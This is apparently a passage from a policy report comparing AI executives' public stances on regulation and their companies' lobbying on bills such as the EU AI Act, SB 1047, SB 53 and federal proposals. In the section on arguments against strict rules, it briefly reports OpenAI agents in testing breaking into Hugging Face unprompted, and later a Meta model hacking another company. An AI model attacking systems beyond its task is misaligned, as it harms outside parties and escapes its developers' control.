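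Amodei regards Anthropic's purpose as a "race to the top", in which it adopts a safety practice first and then uses its success to make competitors copy it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A law would then require every company to follow the practice. He answers the charge about small firms with exemptions, and the November outline covers only companies at or near the frontier.

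Those exemptions don't show whether Anthropic would gain an advantage over its largest rivals. Karpf objected that Amodei asked everyone to slow down when Anthropic was ahead. A slowdown that affects all companies equally keeps the leader in front, and Amodei himself said coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would set Anthropic back more than a rival with a weaker model, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it for research.

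Palihapitiya's complaint about open-source AI is harder to answer with exemptions, because the exemptions depend on how advanced a developer is, not on how it releases its models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't enforce a waiting period on what they do with it, and no regulator can fully reverse the release. A law based on the five principles could make releasing a frontier model openly very difficult, while a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own computers, could comply.

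## Public statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and executives who oppose strict rules

Altman and Amodei both went from strict proposals to mild ones and back again between 2023 and 2026. Few other technology executives did the same, though they lived through the same elections and security incidents. Elon Musk has wanted some kind of AI oversight since 2014 but has seldom said what it should involve. Demis Hassabis did not publish a detailed plan until July 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen have mostly argued that strict rules would do more harm than the technology.

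### Elon Musk

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence. He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He spoke a few months before Altman published his first blog posts on the subject. The remark can't be rated on the strictness scale because he proposed no particular rule.

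Musk was more specific in July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. He said governments would act too late if they waited to react to AI, and should start by setting up an agency to find out what developers were doing. He argued that competition would keep any company from slowing down alone, so regulators would have to make every company pause until it was safe to continue. A legal power like that would score a 5. Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, which was still a small non-profit laboratory, and his car company Tesla was developing self-driving software, so a broad law could have worked against his own interests.

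The open letter Musk signed in March 2023 would have hurt his business interests much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published it on 22 March. The letter called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. That position is a 6, though a temporary one. About two weeks earlier, Musk had registered a company in Nevada called X.AI, which he announced as xAI in July. It had no model close to GPT-4, so it could have spent the six months hiring researchers and buying chips while OpenAI paused its training of more powerful models.

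Musk's signature is therefore weak evidence that he feared AI. It is also weak evidence that he was pretending, because he had been giving the same warning for more than eight years. He risked more in 2024 by supporting California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to his company xAI.

In the first months of 2025, Musk was closer to President Trump than any other AI executive was. He ran the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project, until the end of May. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Musk did not campaign publicly to replace it with the kind of agency he had described to the governors.

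Musk returned to the subject on 12 September 2026 with the words *'Dario is right'*, which Bates (2026) used as a headline. Two days later Trump called the idea behind Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that Musk gave up nothing by endorsing Amodei and had not defended the endorsement against the president by 17 September. Three days is a short time to judge by, but Musk had also named no law, so he asked much less of government in 2026 than in 2017, when he had no frontier company of his own. His growing stake in AI or his dealings with the White House could explain the change. Reduced fear of AI could explain it only if he did not mean what he said about Amodei's warning.

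### Google and the extinction statement

Google's public position at first focused on how AI was used. In January 2020 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote in the Financial Times that governments needed to regulate AI and the only question was how. He was worried about faked videos and harmful uses of facial recognition. He wanted rules in proportion to the risk. He thought existing law was a good starting point for products such as medical devices, but self-driving cars would need new rules. This was a month before the European Commission set out its own plans. His position fits no single step because the strictness would vary by product, and he did not propose a system for approving general-purpose models.

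In May 2023, Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, also signed, but Zuckerberg and Huang did not. The signatories called for the risk to be a global priority but proposed no rule, so this report does not rate the statement. It is still useful evidence because several executives endorsed the same words on the same day. If two of them later asked for different laws, they had still agreed that the danger deserved attention.

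For the next three years Hassabis asked for little that would bind Google. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that the world should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research and has no power over companies, so his proposal rates a 1 at most. In a 2024 Fortune article, he and his colleague James Manyika wanted a regulatory framework that "fosters innovation" and argued that human ingenuity would solve the problems, given enough time and care.

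By July 2026, Hassabis no longer thought the field was taking the time it needed. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He blamed this on a commercial and geopolitical race. He warned of cyberattacks, which frontier models had already made worse, then nuclear and biological threats, and eventually the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves.

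His remedy was a new standards body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes as a non-profit that regulates American brokers, lives on their fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would work as follows:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
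2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them with federal agencies and national laboratories for cyber, biological and other dangers, including signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

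The plan rates a 1 at first and a 4 later, or a 5 if laboratories have to obey when the body calls for a slowdown. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said the time had come for a more "systematic" approach. He had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

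In late November, after moving from running DeepMind to chairing it, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen report that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Governments could satisfy that principle with almost any law, or with none, so his endorsement is much weaker evidence of what he wants than the July plan.

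### Three plans for testing frontier models

By mid-July the heads of three leading laboratories had each backed a published plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, writes that all three wanted independent tests before release, American leadership, and a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't fit the claim about a single body, because it denied CAISI any power to block a release.

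| | Hassabis, July 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises |
| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | Nobody but the developer | The government, for four named dangers |
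| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Developers pay for a yearly audit; CAISI is a government body | Developers may pay the testers, under Anthropic's October draft bill |
| Which models | Those above a score on regularly updated benchmarks | The most capable | Those above a threshold of computing power |
| Step | 1, rising to 4 | 3 | 4 |

Hassabis's choice of benchmarks that rise with the best models addresses David Sacks's objection that the fixed threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would catch too many small firms. But a rising threshold could miss dangerous models. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and two years later ten better models exist. If the threshold has risen with them, a startup could release a model as dangerous as the first without a test. To prevent this, the body would have to keep a separate threshold for each danger instead of a single threshold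 for being among the best.

Industry funding also has advantages. Testing large models requires expensive computers and people whom the laboratories would otherwise hire. A body that charged for each model could grow as companies submitted more of them. CAISI might not be able to, which was one of Khan's objections to OpenAI's plan. But an industry-funded body might be less independent than FINRA, which collects fees from more than 3,000 firms and can offend any one of them without losing much of its income. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten large funders, all with models under test. Hassabis's proposals to put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, and to have it develop tests that the laboratories had not seen, would help.

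The first stage of Hassabis's plan was easy to accept because, as Frazier notes in *Manifesto Destiny* (2026), the federal government was already preparing to screen frontier models for up to a month before release. His position is therefore best judged by the second stage, which would keep failed models off the market. He made that stage conditional on tests that nobody had yet shown to work.

### Microsoft

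Microsoft asked for stricter rules than Google did in 2023. In May its president, Brad Smith, published *Governing AI*, a plan for a new agency to license both the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them. This proposal rates a 4. Licensing would have bound Microsoft, but Microsoft was one of the few companies that already ran such data centres, so it could have met the conditions more easily than a newcomer. Smith still favoured licensing in September, when he spoke to the Senate subcommittee that had earlier heard from Altman and Amodei.

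When Smith testified beside Altman in May 2025, he focused on infrastructure, skills and exports. Microsoft, like OpenAI, had stopped promoting its licensing plan after the president and the Senate majority changed. Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024, was calling for rules again by late 2026. He asked the laboratories in September to coordinate on safety, and in November or early December he told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. He was less specific than Smith had been in 2023, and neither statement shows whether Microsoft would accept a licence today.

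### The arguments against strict rules

Opponents of strict rules have often said that the dangers are exaggerated. About a week after Musk spoke to the governors in 2017, Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", because AI would prevent deaths from disease and car accidents. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Andreessen argued at greater length in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals and so will never want to kill anyone.

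The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against that argument. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, and the attack harmed it whether or not the agents "wanted" to carry it out.

Huang's version is harder to dismiss because he accepts that AI systems can be unsafe. He and Amodei both spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay. Huang told the audience "We don't need any new laws" and advised companies to run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety the top priority but an engineering problem that companies could solve without slowing down (정, 2026, *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). He said that a company that could not confirm a product was safe should not release it, and that if it released a bad one anyway, the market and existing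 product liability law would punish it (虎嗅网, 2026, *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论*).

This works well for ordinary defects, because a company that sells unreliable software loses customers and lawsuits, and so has good reason to fix it before release. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a decision not to release them would not have prevented the break-in. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

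Andreessen and Huang also argue that strict rules protect the leading companies. Andreessen wanted large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large ones and no restrictions on open-source models. He thought the police could use existing laws against people who used AI to commit crimes. At a Paris conference in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei has denied saying this. Hassabis would exempt startups and universities from strict rules, and Amodei also supports exemptions. These partly answer the objection that strict rules protect the leading companies, but they don't help a startup that reaches the frontier.

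Zuckerberg also argues that open models spread power. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), he argued that outsiders can inspect open models for faults, and that large institutions with more computing power could check small groups of bad actors who used the same models. Two years later he made the distribution of power his main subject. In a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July 2026, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or be "a tool that empowers everyone". He followed it with a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discussed.

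Centralisation is a serious danger, and the executives who ask for strict rules fear it too. Altman has said so, and Amodei has written about autocrats who might seize power with AI. They disagree with Zuckerberg about whether wide access makes people safer. It may do so in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair the same faults that attackers are looking for. It is less likely to in biology, since someone who has a new virus can release it in a day and a vaccine takes months. *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by Platformer, complains that Zuckerberg never explained how his approach would deal with an engineered pandemic or any other harm that people can't correct by trial and error. (The author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

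### China and the sale of chips

All three opponents say that strict rules would help China. Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that delayed American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. The argument became stronger that summer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had caught up with the leading models.

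Frazier reports that Zuckerberg would let the government see models earlier in development, so that officials could protect their systems without delaying a release. If testing can also begin earlier, a government could test a model thoroughly without adding a month before release. Zuckerberg and Amodei would still disagree about what should happen to a model that failed.

Although the three men agree about China, Zuckerberg and Huang disagree about export controls on chips. According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), Zuckerberg praised American controls for slowing foreign laboratories and wanted to keep them. Huang had called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Meta buys chips and competes with Chinese laboratories, while Nvidia would like to sell more chips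 in China. Both men start from the premise that America must win, and each supports the export policy that suits his company. This doesn't prove that either is insincere, but it does show that fear of China isn't enough to determine which rules to support.

### Whether the opponents moved

Huang softened his position on exports slightly in December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee summoned him to a hearing on export controls. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both attacked him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling without government as a partner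 (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

His position on AI models had not changed. In his statement, he defended open models as important to America's freedom to innovate and useful for safety research. He acknowledged that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply, but this does not amount to asking for a new law. Since the hearing was about chips, the statement is weak evidence of what he would say about a bill on testing. His last clear answer to that question was the 0 he gave at Dreamforce.

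Zuckerberg has changed his mind about openness more than about regulation. At Schumer's forum in 2023 he raised his hand for regulation with everyone else, and in 2024 he argued that open models were safer. In 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The company then put more effort into models it could keep private and charge for. In August 2026 he announced that Meta would release some open models again and called restricting open-source AI a mistake, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

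In the same essay, he conceded that government policy would be necessary, that developers should adjust their precautions if AI made new biological attacks possible, and that someone should monitor laboratories that achieve recursive self-improvement. He also gave an independent board at Meta the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review each release. Together these rate about a 1 because none carries a legal duty. Frazier, who is sympathetic to the essay, recalls that Facebook once let users vote on its policies and then dropped the scheme, and says people should judge Meta by what it does.

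New evidence about risk seems to have affected Zuckerberg less than it affected Altman. Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, had signed the employees' appeal for tools to slow AI development.

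Andreessen has made the same public case since 2023 and still asks for about as little regulation. His firm backs both startups and large AI companies.

### What distinguishes the executives

| Executive | Main dangers, as he described them in 2026 | How his company makes money from AI | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Sells access to closed models | 5 |
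| Altman | Superintelligence that people can't control | Sells access to closed models | 1, or 5 if made law |
| Hassabis | Cyberattacks, then biological and nuclear threats and loss of control | Google sells closed models and computing, and uses AI in search | 1, rising to 4 |
| Musk | Agreed with Amodei's warning | Sells Grok and rents out data centres | No specific rule |
| Zuckerberg | Concentrated power, falling behind China | Uses AI in Meta's apps; releases some open models | About 1 |
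| Huang | Unreliable products that engineers can fix | Sells chips | 0 |

Political pressure does not explain the differences between these men, because in September 2026 they all faced a president who opposed regulation. 정 reports that on 14 September, in a surprise public phone call during the All-In Summit, Trump and Huang agreed that AI needed no more regulation. Altman still argued for shared standards at the United Nations later that month. Politics better explains shifts that several companies made together, such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's retreat from licensing by 2025.

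The executives who talk most about losing control of AI generally ask for the strictest rules, and Huang, who describes the least danger, asks for none. The exception is Musk, who has warned about AI for longer than anyone else in the table but now asks for almost nothing specific.

But business models produce nearly the same order. A licensing law is a smaller burden on companies with closed models, and a slowdown could reduce demand for chips. Parekh observes that a legal cap on computing power would hurt Nvidia directly, while the limits on capability that Amodei came to prefer would not. So if Huang only wanted to protect chip sales, he should object much less to Amodei's November plan than to a cap on computing power. He has not yet publicly compared the two.

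The simplest commercial explanation, that executives oppose a slowdown because it would reduce their sales, doesn't fit Google well. Google designs AI chips and rents computing to other developers, including Anthropic, so it would lose sales too, but Hassabis supported a slowdown, at least in an emergency. Support for open models doesn't clearly separate the two camps either. Axios reports that in July 2026 Huang organised a letter supporting open weights, which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed as well as Meta. Amodei stopped short of asking for a blanket ban on such models. Someone can therefore support open weights for most models and still want mandatory tests for the most dangerous ones.

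The order of events is more informative. Zuckerberg dismissed talk of doom in 2017, almost six years before Meta released its first Llama model, so he can't have formed that view to defend the company's open-model strategy. He still held it in the year he turned towards private models. Musk and Altman likewise warned of catastrophe before they had an AI company. In these cases the stated belief came first, and it may have influenced the choice of business. People who fear AI are more likely than those who don't to found a laboratory that controls access to its models instead of giving them away. Beliefs and commercial interests would then match even if every executive were sincere.

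Nvidia was already selling chips for AI when Huang began to speak about regulating it, so there are no earlier statements to compare with his later ones. His arguments may be right, but his statements can't show whether he would make them if Nvidia didn't sell those chips.

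## Positions the companies took on actual bills and rules

An executive who calls for regulation in general can have in mind whatever law would suit him best. Once legislators have written a bill, he knows which companies it covers, what they must do and how large the fines are. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which would be almost $2 billion at the rate Anthropic was earning in August 2026. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Both laws regulate AI, but an executive who supports the EU's accepts the risk of a much larger fine.

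Formal positions can still mislead. A company may support a bill because it expects the bill to fail, or because it already does everything the bill requires. It can also stay quiet in public while a trade association opposes the bill on its behalf.

A company can sincerely support regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill, since anyone who wants a good law has reason to oppose a bad one. Outsiders can test this defence by watching what the company does next. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company from the race with Tamarack, opposes a bill for five reasons, and the sponsor changes the bill to meet four of them. Larkspur's reasons were probably real if it then supports the bill, or at least stops fighting it, but probably not if it comes up with five new ones. A company that offers no amendments can still pass the test by proposing another law that would restrict it about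 as much, and supporting that law when it gets the chance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by how people would use them and placed heavy duties, including traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses. This left open how to regulate general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the EU's draft AI law in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work, arguing that another part of the law already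 required labels. It wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 met at least three of these requests. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, it left out the disputed amendment, and it exempted systems that only assist human decisions. Instead, it gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this new category. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents don't show that OpenAI caused them.

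Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. That fairly describes the paper, in which OpenAI listed its precautions and then argued against the label that would have made such precautions compulsory.

But the paper is weaker evidence than it looks for Marcus's view that Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. OpenAI sent it eight months before Altman testified, and Altman himself criticised the Act in public. OpenAI named the clauses it disliked and accepted a replacement, so it passes most of the test, although the replacement was much lighter than a licence.

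The final Act took effect in stages from 2024, with extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went further than the law. The Act bound the companies whether they signed or not, so signing is weak evidence of what they wanted.

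### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first American bill imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers to reach a governor's desk. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required safety and security protocols for models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. Developers would also have had to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a model down, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. The bill did not require a licence, but it let the state attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous model, so it rates a 4 on the strictness scale, the same as Anthropic's 2026 draft bill.

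In July 2024 Anthropic sent the legislature a letter headed "Support if Amended". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists several of its requests. Anthropic wanted no penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, a rule that cloud companies identify their largest customers, and all mention of criminal penalties. (The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors.)

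An Assembly committee adopted many of these changes on 15 August. Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. He also said the rules should come from the federal government rather than a patchwork of state laws (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

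Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta said the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. On 26 August Musk wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. The legislature passed it two days later. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law based on the size of models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

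Some people who don't run AI companies also opposed SB 1047. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on 19 August that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the amendments. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, represents part of Silicon Valley, so she wasn't entirely disinterested, but the letter makes it plausible to want regulation and still dislike SB 1047.

OpenAI defended its position by saying it wanted a federal law. That summer it supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the federal AI Safety Institute into law but would not have required developers to do anything. The next test of that claim came seven months later, when the White House asked companies what federal policy they wanted.

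Amodei gave a fuller account of Anthropic's position in a post on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He says Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them hated it. For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill and drafting alternative structures for it. He also read public choice economics to test the charge of regulatory capture, and decided that the charge made little sense as critics applied it to AI. He then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He says he called the governor to repeat Anthropic's support, and that one investor made extreme threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright.

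This is his own account, given two years later in answer to a critic. The public letters are consistent with it, since Anthropic named clauses, proposed replacements and came to favour the bill after legislators made some of the changes it wanted. But the strategy failed by its own standard. The amendments weakened the bill without winning over any of the large companies, and Newsom's objection to the size threshold had little to do with what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei thinks safety advocates made matters worse by pushing a bill that was too strong and too partisan, which helped build the coalition against regulation that dominated the next two years. He may be right, but the same companies might also have organised against a milder bill.

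### The White House consultation and the moratorium

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan, and the companies replied in March. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. This rates a 1. OpenAI had opposed the state bill SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the rules should be federal, but when it could propose federal rules, it asked for none that would bind it. Its defence of that opposition therefore did not hold up in 2025. Altman's mild answers in his Senate testimony two months later can't have been only a reaction to how senators phrased their questions, because his company had already put the same position in writing.

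Google also asked for preemption, and Meta defended open models. Anthropic concentrated on export controls, security at the laboratories, and the government's capacity to test models for national security threats. Its main recommendations did not include the transparency law it had argued for the previous October. Anthropic had some reason to leave out a law that only Congress could pass, since the White House was asking what the administration should do. But OpenAI had asked for preemption, which also requires Congress.

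In May 2025 the House of Representatives went further than OpenAI's submission, passing a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause scores 0 on the scale. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had urged the Senate to keep it. At Altman's May hearing, a senator asked him about a ten-year "learning period" for the states. Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant, but that one federal approach with a light touch sounded great.

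In the New York Times on 5 June, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He argued that it was far too blunt because AI could change the world within two years, and that it would leave the country with no state rules and no national policy to fall back on. He also said that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws.

The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise, but Blackburn withdrew, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The idea was less unpopular than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

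Amodei wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had spent most of 2025 and 2026 defending against several attempts to preempt state laws, and that this was part of the reason some government departments were hostile to it. If so, Anthropic damaged its relations with those departments by taking a position that would not have hurt its smaller competitors. Blocking a moratorium also preserved state laws that Anthropic would have to obey. This does not fit the capture explanation well, although Anthropic could more easily afford to comply with several different state laws than a startup could.

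### Transparency laws in three states

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, dropped most of what had made SB 1047 controversial and became law in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it followed the EU code of practice or had a testing agreement with CAISI. The EU code would have been a reasonable substitute because it is backed by similar duties, but the CAISI agreements were voluntary. Neither Google nor Meta endorsed the bill before it passed, though Meta later called the law a positive step.

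Critics have accused Anthropic of supporting a watered-down law in SB 53. Amodei replies, in the post translated by 凤凰网, that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. He says the bill's author had to compromise to get at least one other large company to be neutral. Anthropic could support his account of the draft by publishing it. He also says SB 53's passage let Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

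The original, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When the state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic had no official position, and its co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that he worried it could burden smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and signed it in December. Both Anthropic and OpenAI then supported it. Anthropic's earlier hesitation did not match its general stance, since it was asking for more regulation than any of its rivals. The final version's smaller penalties and narrower duties lend some support to Clark's concern, but Anthropic did much less to improve this bill than it had done for SB 1047.

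Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, added a requirement that developers' disclosures be independently verified. It falls between a 2 and a 3. Amodei calls it the strongest such law in the country and says Anthropic played a key part in passing it. OpenAI praised all three laws in July 2026 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states create a national standard before Congress acts by passing laws that mirror one another.

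This was a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed all state regulation of frontier AI. But the approach would work only if the states agreed with each other, and Lehane warned them against "policy creep". He did not want states to conduct highly technical reviews or manage national security risks. So OpenAI supported state laws about as strict as the existing ones and resisted stricter ones.

OpenAI's position changed again in September, when it backed four California bills, including bills on independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Newsom had signed two of them the day before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Unless the company had told legislators earlier, its support for those two came too late to affect them. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not commented on a proposal that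 week from Florida's attorney general, which included criminal sanctions and a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. A company could reasonably oppose giving a state prosecutor that power, so OpenAI's position on the same power in federal hands would be more informative. Its June blueprint for Congress, which denied CAISI a veto, suggests that it would not accept such a federal power.

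### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 assigned model evaluations under its voluntary testing framework to the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported. Yet the same week OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory and assign it to CAISI, a civilian body. Lehane also said it was unclear how capable a model would have to be before the NSA scrutinised it.

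Altman's praise rates a 1 and his company's proposal a 3. This mismatch has a good defence, because OpenAI proposed a stricter alternative within days and a president can't create every legal duty that Congress can. Altman was in Washington that week to meet officials and members of both parties, so he had an obvious reason to be polite about the order. Amodei also welcomed the order, as an incremental step, but said in the same passage that Anthropic wanted more.

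On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

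For 19 days, the government used a power much like the one Amodei wanted Congress to create, but without the protections against political favouritism he wanted alongside it. OpenAI responded a few weeks later by asking for consistency. Lehane wrote that neither "an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws" would produce a coherent system. Both companies had now experienced arbitrary enforcement, which could make a sincere supporter of strict rules more cautious about how Congress wrote them.

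### Two federal bills

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and froze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

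In July OpenAI called their work "a productive step forward" and said many of the provisions deserved support. That matched its own blueprint, which combined mandatory testing with eventual preemption of state laws. In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws without passing a rigorous federal law. But by September it was showing congressional offices a draft bill that would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had helped to pass.

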